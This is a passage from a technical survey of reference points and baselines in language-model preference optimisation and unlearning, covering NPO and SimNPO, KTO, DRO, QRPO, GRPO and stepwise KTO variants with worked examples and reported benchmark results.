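Suppose the retrained model would give each of two hypothetical answers a log-probability of −60 nats. The original model gives one of them −5 nats because it memorised it, and gives the other, which it barely learned, −58. The memorised answer has to lose 55 nats to match the retrained model, but with β = 0.1, NPO's weight on it has fallen to 0.04 by the time it has lost 40. The other answer reaches its target after losing 2 nats, when its weight is still 0.90, so NPO keeps pushing it far below the target.

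Fan and colleagues measured this by splitting TOFU's 5% forget set in half and training the original model on only one half. They then applied NPO to both halves. Forget quality was 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the other. They attribute the gap to the weight shrinking when the reference policy gives an answer high probability. This is misleading for the start of training, when the trained policy gives the answer the same probability and every weight is 1, as they also point out. The weights are too small later, when the memorised answer's probability still has to fall a long way.

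They also object to those equal weights, which make NPO behave almost like gradient ascent on every example in the first pass. They found that the model lost more of its general ability early on with NPO than with their alternative.

That alternative, SimNPO, borrows SimPO's length-normalised score:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ( −(β/|y|) log π_θ(y | x) − γ )

They recommend γ = 0, so the reference point is again zero, but on a different scale. An average log-probability of zero per token means that the model is certain of every token. All real answers lie below that point, and the weight is largest for those closest to it:

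W′ = (1/|y|) · 2 σ( (β/|y|) log π_θ(y | x) )

With β = 2.5, SimNPO gives a memorised answer at −0.1 nats per token a weight of 0.88/|y| and an unfamiliar one at −2 a weight of 0.013/|y|. NPO would give both a weight of 1 at the start of training. *LACUNA* (2026) also notes that NPO's weight depends on the ratio of the two policies, while SimNPO's depends only on the current model's likelihood.

| Test | Measure | Before | NPO | SimNPO |
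|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, split | forget quality, memorised half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| | forget quality, other half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| | general ability | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| TOFU 5% | forget quality | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| | general ability | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 10% | forget quality | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| | general ability | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| MUSE, news | knowledge to be kept | 54.31 | 37.58 | 39.65 |
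| MUSE, books | knowledge to be kept | 67.01 | 23.71 | 48.27 |
| WMDP | MMLU accuracy | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

MUSE tests whether models can forget news articles or the Harry Potter books, and WMDP tests whether they can forget hazardous biological knowledge. SimNPO did better in every row. The split test gives the most striking result, but it is artificial, since the model had never learned half of what it had to forget. On ordinary TOFU, forget quality is a p-value, so 0.79 and 0.99 both mean that the test found no difference from the retrained model, and the higher score doesn't show a closer match. The gains in retained ability are more convincing, especially on the books.

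It is uncertain how much of this comes from dropping the reference policy, because SimNPO also divides by length. NPO adds up the log-ratios of all tokens, so the probability of long answers falls faster. On TOFU, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. Fan and colleagues found that dividing by length helped even at β = 0, where neither NPO nor SimNPO uses the reference policy in its weight. Testing a version of NPO that divides the implied reward by length but keeps the reference policy would separate the effects of the two changes. Fan and colleagues also searched different ranges of retain-loss weights on TOFU, 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO and 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO.

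Later work disagrees more about the remedy than about the problem. *IMU* (2025) agrees that the bias exists but proposes weighting examples by their estimated influence on the model instead. In its test, NPO quickly reduced accuracy on the forget set to about 2.4% and held it there, while accuracy elsewhere kept falling, from 92.01% to 85.89%. That is what one would expect if NPO keeps training against examples the model has already forgotten, though any continued training could also reduce accuracy elsewhere.

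*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) makes the opposite criticism of SimNPO. SimNPO's loss has no term that controls deviation from the original model, and in the paper's experiments the trained model often moved far from the original and lost much of its ability, even when training included data to be kept. NPO has no such term for other texts either, since the reference policy appears only in the reward of the forget set's answers, but it slows down once an answer's log-probability has dropped by a fixed amount. With β = 2.5, SimNPO still has 15% of its maximum weight at −1 nat per token, so a well-memorised answer of 200 tokens may have to lose 200 nats or more before the weight becomes small. This could explain why SimNPO forgets memorised text more thoroughly and why it can do more damage.

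### When zero is a safe choice

Zero is best supported when a dataset's desirable answers are better than the model's own and differ from the undesirable ones mainly in quality, as in CLAIR. Even there, the paired runs support zero but the unpaired runs are evidence against it. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept zero in a narrower case, when the model has already been fine-tuned on the same desirable answers. Zero is also reasonable when memory permits only one or two examples per step, because a KL estimate would then be mostly noise. In KTO's ablation, using zero lowered GSM8K and BBH scores by a few points, but a bad estimate may lower them at least as much.

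Zero is a poor choice when the desirable answers are worse than what the model already writes, because the loss then trains the model to write more like them. A better estimate of the KL divergence wouldn't help, because KTO also makes those answers more likely. Zero also fails when the goal is a certain final probability instead of a certain change in probability, as in unlearning texts that the model remembers to very different degrees. Jung and colleagues found that a zero reference point kept the model too close to its starting point when used with BCO's logarithmic loss, although the low learning rate may have contributed.

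The quality of the desirable answers is the easiest of these conditions to check before training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, scoring each pair with an existing reward model and choosing between APO-zero and APO-down pair by pair, because a real dataset usually contains pairs suited to each. For single answers, a quicker check is to have the model answer a few hundred of the prompts and count how often the reward model prefers the dataset's desirable answer to the model's own.

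## A separate reference point for each prompt

A fixed zero, a batch estimate and a running average each apply the same reference point to every prompt in an update. But typical answers to an easy prompt are better than those to a hard one, and a baseline computed for each prompt can account for this. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) trains a second network to predict the baseline. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) estimates it from answers sampled from the reference policy before training, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) estimates it from answers sampled from the current model during training. All three subtract the baseline from a numerical reward for each answer instead of from the implied reward. The numerical reward may come from a reward model, a program that checks the answer, or a user's thumbs-up counted as 1.

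### Three baselines for one prompt

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and let β = 1. The reference policy's answers have a mean reward of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. The partition function is

Z = 0.5e + 0.3 + 0.2/e = 1.73

so log Z is 0.55. Dividing each of the three terms by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042, and a mean reward of 0.74.

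| Baseline | Value | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| mean reward of the reference policy's answers | 0.30 | GRPO at the first step |
| β log Z | 0.55 | DRO at its optimum; QRPO, but with quantiles in place of rewards; losses that fix the reference point at zero |
| mean reward of the optimal policy's answers | 0.74 | KTO with an exact z₀, and GRPO, if training reaches the optimal policy |

The difference between 0.74 and 0.55 is the KL divergence of the optimal policy, 0.19 nats. The choice of baseline would matter for a very rare fourth answer worth 0.6, which the optimal policy would make more probable even though it is worse than that policy's average answer.

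Suppose an easier prompt has the same probabilities but rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Its optimal policy is the same, but log Z rises to 2.55. If a loss subtracts the average of the two log Z values, 1.55, on both prompts, even the best answer to the harder prompt is 0.55 below the baseline, so training lowers the probability of all three answers. On the easier prompt, the two best answers are above the baseline, so training raises the probability of both. If every answer reached the probability that this shared baseline implies, the probabilities would add up to 0.37 on the harder prompt and 2.72 on the easier one. No policy can reach a total of 2.72, and a real model that reached 0.37 would put the other 63% of the probability on answers outside the data.

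KTO can have the same problem because of its labels. A person who calls an answer good only if it is worth more than 1.5 would label all three answers to the harder prompt undesirable, and KTO would lower their probabilities whatever the value of z₀.

### A learned value

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, introduced DRO for data with single answers. Under the optimal policy, an answer's reward minus β log Z(x) equals β times its implied reward. DRO puts a trainable function V(x) in the place of β log Z(x) and penalises departures from this equation:

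L_DRO = ½ E[ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β r_θ(x, y) )² ]

Here r is the given reward and r_θ is the implied reward. The average is over the dataset, and μ is the policy that generated its answers. Richemond and colleagues prove that if μ and the reference policy can produce the same answers, the loss has a single optimum, which consists of the optimal policy and V(x) = β log Z(x).

For a single training example, DRO's gradient weight is β times the distance between r − V and β r_θ. It is zero when the implied reward r_θ equals its target, (r − V)/β, and grows with distance on either side. Because the weight does not saturate, a wrongly scored answer can have a large effect in DRO, whereas KTO would give it little weight.

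The value function moves towards the average of r − β r_θ over a prompt's answers in the dataset. In the toy example, if those answers come from the reference policy, this average is 0.30 at the first step, when all implied rewards are zero. It rises as the policy trains and ends at 0.55. At the optimum, r − β r_θ is the same for every answer, so the baseline's final value doesn't depend on how often each answer appears in the dataset.

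In ordinary reinforcement learning, a value function only reduces noise. The average of ∇ log π_θ over the model's own answers is zero, so subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. That average is generally not zero when another policy wrote the answers, and a wrong V then biases the result. With V fixed at 0 in the toy example and data from the reference policy, the policy with the lowest loss has probabilities of 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06, so it falls short of the optimum. Richemond and colleagues bound the error in general. If π_V is the best policy for a fixed V, and V^π is the value function that would suit π_V, then for every answer

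| log( π_V / π_opt ) | ≤ (2/β) · max | ( V^π(x) − V(x) ) · ( 1 − π_V(y | x)/μ(y | x) ) |

where the maximum is over answers y. The bound is zero if V is right, and also if the trained policy itself wrote the data.

The theorem does not show a problem that arises when each prompt has only one answer. If each prompt occurs once, a value network that memorised the rewards could set V(x) = r(x, y) and bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. DRO would then train the policy only to the extent that the value network has to give similar prompts similar values.

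### DRO against KTO

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with two T5 language models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. PaLM 2 judged the answers. DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one, with standard deviations of about one percentage point across five sets of 1,000 prompts.

The two methods differed in much more than their baselines. DRO was trained on graded rewards, while KTO was trained only on whether an answer's reward was above its minibatch's average. That rule can label the best answer to a hard prompt undesirable if the minibatch also contains easier prompts. KTO also did best at β = 5, the largest of the three values tried, so a larger value might have narrowed the gap.

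An ablation on the smaller model tests the baseline more directly. It compares one value for the whole batch with several, and a separate value network with one that shares the policy's parameters. It measures each variant by its win rate against the model before DRO training.

| | One value per batch | Several values |
|---|---|---|
| separate value network | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

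The finer baseline added 4.5 points with a separate network but slightly lowered the score with a shared one. The paper in one place describes this baseline as a value per token, so part of the gain may come from differences within an answer. Still, this comparison is better evidence against sharing a baseline across prompts than the comparison with KTO, because the reward and the loss stay the same.

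DRO requires storing and training a second network for V. A version that avoids this by replacing V with the batch average of r − β r_θ improved on the starting model but did worse than full DRO. Changing the value network's learning rate by a factor of 50 moved the win rate only between 76.8% and 79.1%. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) also criticizes DRO for treating a whole answer as one action, which adds up any rewards for individual reasoning steps and discards the information about which step earned them.

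### Why quantiles make the partition function computable

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, keep the same squared loss but need no value network. They first rewrite the partition function as an average over the reference policy's answers:

Z(x) = E[ exp( r(x, Y)/β ) ], with Y drawn from π_ref

Estimating Z by averaging over a few sampled answers is unreliable because rare answers with high rewards dominate the average of the exponentiated rewards. If the toy prompt with β = 0.1 also had an answer worth 2 that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 attempts, that answer would contribute about 48,500 to Z, while the common answer worth 1 contributes about 11,000. A sample of 20 answers would miss the rare one 99.8% of the time, and the estimate of β log Z would then be about 0.93 instead of 1.10. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards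 follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 takes about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, which is more than 10⁴⁰.

QRPO avoids the estimate by changing the reward. An answer's quantile reward q(x, y) is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that beats or equals 90% of them has a quantile reward of 0.9, whatever the original scale. If the original rewards are continuous, the quantile rewards of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

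Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

This number is the same for every prompt. The loss is the average of

( q(x, y) − β log Z − β r_θ(x, y) )²

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so training raises an answer's probability only if the answer is among the best 23% of what the reference policy would write. The target implied reward is +2.3 nats for the best answer and −7.7 nats for the worst.

The subtracted constant is the same for every prompt, but the comparison is still specific to each prompt because the quantile has already adjusted for difficulty. The easy and hard prompts in the toy example have identical quantile rewards. Converting rewards to quantiles also discards the size of the differences between them. If all the answers to a prompt score between 0.50 and 0.51, the loss separates them as strongly as answers that range from 0 to 1.

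The formula holds only for continuous rewards. The three toy answers have quantile rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. At β = 1, the correct log Z is 0.74 (equal to the earlier 0.74 only by coincidence), but the formula gives 0.54. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate formula that uses the estimated frequency of each value.

Matrenok and colleagues' training runs were consistent with this threshold. In one preference dataset, the preferred answers had an average quantile reward of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.77, the preferred answers became more probable and the rejected ones less. At β = 0.01 and below, where the threshold is at least 0.95, both became less probable. In QRPO, a fall in the probability of preferred answers therefore follows from the target, whereas in DPO it is a side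 effect that the loss doesn't control. But QRPO at low β doesn't determine where the lost probability goes either, and Matrenok and colleagues saw such runs improve quickly and then degrade sharply.

### How many reference answers QRPO needs

The quantile is estimated from n reference answers, with a standard deviation of √( q(1 − q)/n ). Dividing this by β gives the error in the target, in nats. The table uses β = 0.1.

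| Reference answers per prompt | Error for a median answer (nats) | Error for an answer at q = 0.91 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Matrenok and colleagues varied n, the number of reference answers, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the reference policy had written the training answers, the test reward rose steadily with n. When a stronger model had written them, one or three reference answers worked almost as well as many. The stronger model's answers mostly beat the reference policy's, so a larger sample rarely changes the result of the comparison. At β = 0.1, training on the reference policy's own answers worked better even with fairly few samples. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's answers worked best overall.

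They then compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, training 225 models with each method. REBEL trains the model so that the difference between two answers' implied rewards matches the difference between their given rewards. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on Magpie-Air, a dataset of synthetic chats, or on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
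|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

REBEL is the closest comparison, since it also uses graded rewards and a squared loss but takes a second answer as the baseline. QRPO leads it by 4 to 10 points. Part of this lead may come from QRPO replacing rewards with quantiles, which REBEL did not do. QRPO's lead over SimPO is small or absent. On a set of programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a solution passes, the average pass rate was 32.7% after QRPO and 30.2% after DPO, each plus or minus about a point. Matrenok and colleagues left out KTO because they considered it too far from the reinforcement-learning objective and because Meng and colleagues had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO.

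These results don't show that a precise baseline matters, because QRPO used only one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one, the quantile reward is 1 if the training answer scores at least as high as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where a quantile reward of 1 gives a target of +8 nats and a reward of 0 gives −3,325. At these settings, the loss works much like one based on a binary label for whether the answer beat the reference policy.

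QRPO's extra computation comes before training, when the reference policy generates n answers to every prompt and the reward model scores them. With 60,000 prompts and three answers each, that is 180,000 answers. Later runs can reuse them as long as the reference policy stays the same.

### The mean of a group

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, samples a group of G answers to each prompt from the current model. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes how it replaces PPO's value network with the group's own statistics. An answer with reward R_i gets the advantage

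A_i = ( R_i − mean(R) ) / std(R)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the G rewards. Apart from the clipping of large changes, training raises answers with a positive advantage and lowers the others, in proportion to its size. The baseline moves with the model. In the toy example, the group mean is 0.30 on average at the start and would be 0.74 if the model reached the optimal policy, so an answer worth 0.6 would count as a gain early on and as a loss later.

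Many reasoning tasks have only two rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group, each correct answer has an advantage of √( (1 − p̂)/p̂ ) and each incorrect one −√( p̂/(1 − p̂) ). The rarer outcome therefore always has the larger weight per answer. With two correct answers out of eight, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, and with six they are +0.58 and −1.73.

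This also links GRPO to DPO. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO's objective for binary rewards as a contrast between the group's correct and incorrect answers. Without clipping, the update for one prompt follows

√( p̂(1 − p̂) ) · ( s̄₊ − s̄₋ )

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradients of log π_θ over the correct and the incorrect answers. The difference between two averages equals the average difference over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and each of those differences is the direction of a DPO update. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves this and calls the two methods pairwise equivalent "up to positive weighting".

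The equivalence doesn't cover how much weight each example gets, which the reference point controls. DPO's weight for a pair is β σ(−βm), which shrinks as the margin m grows. GRPO's weight depends on the share of correct answers, so a prompt keeps its influence until the model gets it right almost always or almost never. GRPO also samples new pairs as it trains, whereas DPO normally reuses old ones.

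### Small groups

If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every R_i equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with groups of eight, where a hard question produces no correct answer and an easy one uses more samples than it needs. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that all G answers are correct or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

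| Chance of a correct answer | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 68% | 17% | 2.8% | below 0.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) concludes that the group size needed depends on a prompt's difficulty. It also traces the differences between the three methods to how they use the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO skips groups in which it is zero. If p̂ is the fraction of correct answers in a group, GRPO weights the prompt by √(p̂(1 − p̂)) and Dr. GRPO weights it by p̂(1 − p̂). A group with one correct answer in eight therefore has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group in GRPO, but 44% in Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives very hard and very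 easy prompts relatively more weight.

In a group of two with different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards, so each answer is in effect the baseline for the other, as in DPO. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a paper called "It Takes Two" found that groups of two matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks, even though two answers seem too few to estimate the model's average well. Its explanation is that GRPO works mainly through the contrast between good and bad answers and gains little from an accurate mean.

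Spreading the samples over more prompts may matter too. Sixteen answers can form one group on a single prompt or eight pairs on different prompts. At a success rate of 50%, an average of four of the eight pairs would be mixed, meaning they contain both a success and a failure. At 5%, the average falls to about 0.8 pairs, while the single group has a 56% chance of being mixed. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) also found that groups of 8 generally did better than groups of 16 to 128. However, it tested classical control tasks, where parallel episodes visit different states and their mean is a less suitable baseline.

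### KL estimates from the model's own answers

Sampling from the current model also improves the estimate of its drift. The average implied reward over the model's own answers is, by definition, an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, whereas KTO's estimate uses dataset answers paired with the wrong prompts.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators. K1 is the implied reward, log(π_θ/π_ref). K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π_θ. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. In practice, the code computes each estimator per token and sums it over the answer. The next table instead applies both to whole answers in the toy example, with the optimal policy as the current model.

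| | Probability under the current model | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer worth 1 | 0.784 | +0.45 | 0.09 |
| answer worth 0 | 0.173 | −0.55 | 0.18 |
| answer worth −1 | 0.042 | −1.55 | 2.16 |
| mean over the current model's answers | | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| standard deviation | | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| mean over the reference policy's answers | | −0.25 | 0.53 |

Both estimators give the correct 0.19 on the model's own answers. On the reference policy's answers, K1 is negative, so KTO's clamp would raise it to zero, and K3 is almost three times too high. Using an estimator that can't go negative therefore doesn't remove the need to sample from the model itself.

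Shah and colleagues study the KL divergence as a penalty on drift, a use that requires the estimate to have a correct gradient as well as a correct value. A training program can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. Adding K1 to the loss has no effect on average, because automatic differentiation does not account for how the parameters change which answers the model samples. The remaining term is the average of ∇ log π_θ, which is zero. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives an unbiased gradient. K3 gives a biased gradient in either place, and GRPO adds it to the loss.

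They trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with each combination. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

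KTO doesn't differentiate through its reference point, so only the reference point's value would need to be correct. Averaging K1 over a few of the current model's answers to each prompt would give an unbiased z₀ per prompt, but it would require generating text throughout training. The samples also have to be recent. Large systems often generate answers with a slightly older copy of the model, and Shah and colleagues note that none of the four combinations then has an unbiased gradient.

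### Keeping the reference policy close

Generating answers is slow. In Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh's *Humanline* (2025), GRPO took more than 12 times as long with fresh samples as with a fixed dataset. The paper, whose last author also developed KTO, examines whether training on old answers can reach the same quality if the reference point changes with the model.

This method keeps each loss but changes the implied rewards used in it. Every k steps, the code copies the policy into the reference policy just before the next parameter update, so the reference lags slightly behind. The hard update in TR-DPO makes the two policies identical instead. The code also limits each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and +1.5 nats. Since implied rewards now measure only recent changes, they stay small, and a reference point computed from them should stay close to zero.

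On instruction following, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times higher when trained with DPO, KTO or GRPO on fresh samples instead of a fixed dataset. With both changes, training on the fixed dataset closed this gap for all three losses. Copying the policy accounted for most of the improvement. Copying it after the parameter update, as TR-DPO does, worked less well. With copying at every step, GRPO on the fixed dataset took about twice as long as before, but still far less time than with fresh samples.

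The experiments don't isolate the effect of the reference point, because changing the reference policy changes every implied reward as well as any average of them. For KTO, *Humanline* keeps the estimate from mismatched pairs, so all prompts in a batch still share one value. The results also depended on the quality of the fixed data, and were clearly worse when training used the quarter of the answers that were least probable under the initial model. In mathematical reasoning, the reward collapsed when the current policy was copied into the reference policy at every step. Copying it every 12 to 24 steps matched the performance of ordinary GRPO while drawing new samples 64 times less often.

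## KTO's reference point for reasoning steps, code and diffusion models

The reference points described so far apply to whole text answers. Researchers have also used KTO to train on smaller units, such as one step of a mathematical solution or one function of a program, and to train diffusion models, which produce an image or text by gradually refining it. In these cases, another quantity replaces the implied reward, so the reference point has to change too.

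### How length sets the size of the reference point

An answer's implied reward is a sum over its tokens, so it is also a sum over consecutive steps s₁, s₂ and so on:

r_θ(x, y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n, where r_h = log [ π_θ(s_h | x, s_<h) / π_ref(s_h | x, s_<h) ]

Here s_<h stands for the steps before step h. The KL divergence is the average of this sum over the model's own answers, so it also splits into one term per step. KTO's reference point for a whole answer adds up the average rewards of all the steps, so it is normally far too high for any single step.

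If a model's solutions have eight steps of 25 tokens each and its drift averages 0.1 nats per token, the reference point is 20 nats for a whole solution and 2.5 nats for a step. The table gives the gradient weights of two steps at β = 0.1, without the common factor β.

| Step | Reward (nats) | Weight at 2.5 | Weight at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| desirable | +5 | 0.246 | 0.149 |
| undesirable | −5 | 0.218 | 0.070 |

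The desirable step gained twice as much as an average step, but against the whole-answer reference point it counts as a loss of 15 nats. The undesirable step's weight falls by two thirds. If the solutions were ten times as long, with steps of the same length, the whole-answer reference point would be 200 nats and both weights would be below 10⁻⁸.

The effect of β also depends on length. At β = 0.1, a step that lies 5 nats from its reference point still has 94% of the maximum weight, so the loss hardly saturates on short steps. An error of a few nats in the step-level reference point therefore makes little difference, unless β is larger for steps than for whole answers.

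### Reasoning steps in mathematics

A model can reach a correct result through faulty reasoning, and KTO on whole answers rewards the faulty steps along with the rest. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, therefore used two kinds of label. A program checks the final result against the known one, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which is given the correct solution, labels each intermediate step as positive or negative. Their loss adds a second KTO loss to the ordinary one. In this second loss, the step's reward r_h replaces the implied reward, and the reference point is

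z_step = KL( π_θ(s′_h | x, s′_<h) ‖ π_ref(s′_h | x, s′_<h) )

The primes mark text that the trained model could generate, so the average covers the steps it could write at position h in its own solutions.

The methods section of *Step-KTO* defines this quantity but gives no estimator. KTO's mismatched pairs are hard to apply to individual steps, because the code would have to put a step from one solution after the opening steps of another, and the two may not have the same number of steps.

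Steps also differ in length. In one sample solution, the first step restates the problem in two sentences, while the third works out all seven terms of a binomial expansion. With a drift of 0.02 nats per token, a 40-token step would average 0.8 nats and a 400-token step 8 nats. A single reference point for all steps would then have the same fault as a whole-answer reference point, on a smaller scale.

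Lin and colleagues argue that z_step stops the model from gaining reward merely by diverging from the reference policy. Their argument applies KTO's original intuition to steps, and it fails for the same reason as the original if the code treats z_step as a constant.

They trained the smallest model for three rounds and the others for one. In each round, the current model wrote eight solutions to every problem, and they kept at most two pairs per problem so that methods based on pairs could use the same amount of data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer.

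| Model | Test | Before | KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | MATH-500 | 53.4 | 60.6 | 63.2 |
| | AMC23 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 47.5 |
| | AIME24 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | MATH-500 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| | AMC23 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| | AIME24 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| | AMC23 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
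| | AIME24 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 30.0 |

Step-KTO never scored below KTO, but the margins are small. Its 2.6-point lead with the smallest model on MATH-500 is 13 of 500 problems, and a score near 62% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 12.5-point lead on AMC23 is five of 40 problems, and AIME24 has only 30 problems.

The evidence for better reasoning is even weaker. Another language model checked the smallest model's MATH-500 solutions that reached the correct answer, and found errors in 21.1% of them after KTO and 19.9% after Step-KTO. If these were the same single answers used to measure accuracy, 64 of 303 solutions were flawed after KTO and 63 of 316 after Step-KTO. Step-KTO would then have produced 14 more sound solutions but only one fewer flawed solution.

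The published comparisons don't show whether z_step contributes to Step-KTO's gain. Step-KTO adds step labels, a second loss and a second reference point, z_step, together, and no published run keeps the step labels but fixes z_step at zero.

Step-DPO avoids the length problem by comparing pairs of steps. It takes a faulty step and samples a correct continuation from the same point, so the rejected step is the reference point and is usually similar in length to the correct one. In the first round, Step-DPO reached 56.8% on MATH-500, compared with 59.4% for Step-KTO and 56.2% for KTO. However, building the pairs requires extra sampling, and Step-DPO learns only from problems where that sampling succeeds.

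### Functions in a program

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, published in August 2026, applies the stepwise loss to programs under the name STEP-KTODER. A large code model splits a reference solution into functions and writes tests for each one. The model being trained then fills in the function bodies. The dataset's own tests are used to label the whole program, and the new tests are used to label each function. These new tests run each function inside the reference program so that faults elsewhere do not affect its label.

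A function's reward is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The loss has one reference point for whole programs and another for functions. The function-level reference point is the KL divergence for the text of function i, given the preceding functions in the program being scored. In Step-KTO's definition, by contrast, the model also generates the preceding steps. The difference matters when the earlier functions are unusual, because the model's divergence from the reference model may depend on them. The paper's equations and training settings do not give an estimator for the function-level reference point either.

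The reference programs averaged about 2.8 functions, so a whole-program reference point would be roughly 2.8 times too high for an average function. In a program with a single function, the function and the program have the same reward, so the same reference point suits both. If their labels also agree, the function-level loss only repeats the program-level loss with a different coefficient. STEP-KTODER therefore applies the function-level loss only to programs with at least two tested functions. Lowering that minimum to one reduced the scores on the two hardest benchmarks to those of plain KTO.

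In the main robustness test, a Qwen code model with 3 billion parameters was trained with KTO and with STEP-KTODER, using three random seeds. Its average pass rate on BigCodeBench Hard was 11.3% with KTO and 12.8% with STEP-KTODER, and on LiveCodeBench it was 10.9% and 12.3%. STEP-KTODER scored higher on both benchmarks with every seed, but on the five easier benchmarks the averages differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 tasks, so the gain there is about two tasks.

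The ablations suggest that this gain comes from the labels. Some programs passed the dataset's tests even though one of their functions failed its own tests. When training ignored these conflicts, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell from 12.8% to 11.5% in a single run, matching KTO's score. When a language model judged the functions instead of tests, the score fell to 9.5%. The model agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, so it labelled many sound functions as faulty. Both changes removed the gain while keeping the same definition of the function-level reference point, which no ablation changed.

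The result with the language-model judge is also a reason for caution about Step-KTO, which gets its step labels in a similar way. However, Step-KTO's judge is given the correct solution and instructed to use the negative label only for clear errors that block progress.

Another test changed the balance between desirable and undesirable examples, which a reference point also affects. Raising the coefficient on undesirable programs from 1 to 2.5 cut the LiveCodeBench score from 12.7% to 4.9%, while the same change for undesirable functions left it at 12.7%. This suggests but does not prove that an error in the whole-program reference point would do more harm than a similar shift of weight at the function level.

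Shorter units may also be less noisy. Training a DeepSeek model on a Qwen model's programs instead of its own lowered its LiveCodeBench score by 1.5 points with KTO and 0.4 points with STEP-KTODER. According to the paper, log-ratios are unreliable on another model's text, and a short function accumulates less of the error. If the errors of individual tokens were independent, a unit four times as long would have four times the average drift but only twice the noise. The explanation is plausible, but the paper includes no measurement of the noise.

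### Images and single denoising steps

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Many paths lead to the same image, and the image's probability is a sum over all of them, which nobody can compute in practice. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to this case by scoring one denoising step at a time. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, replaces the implied reward with

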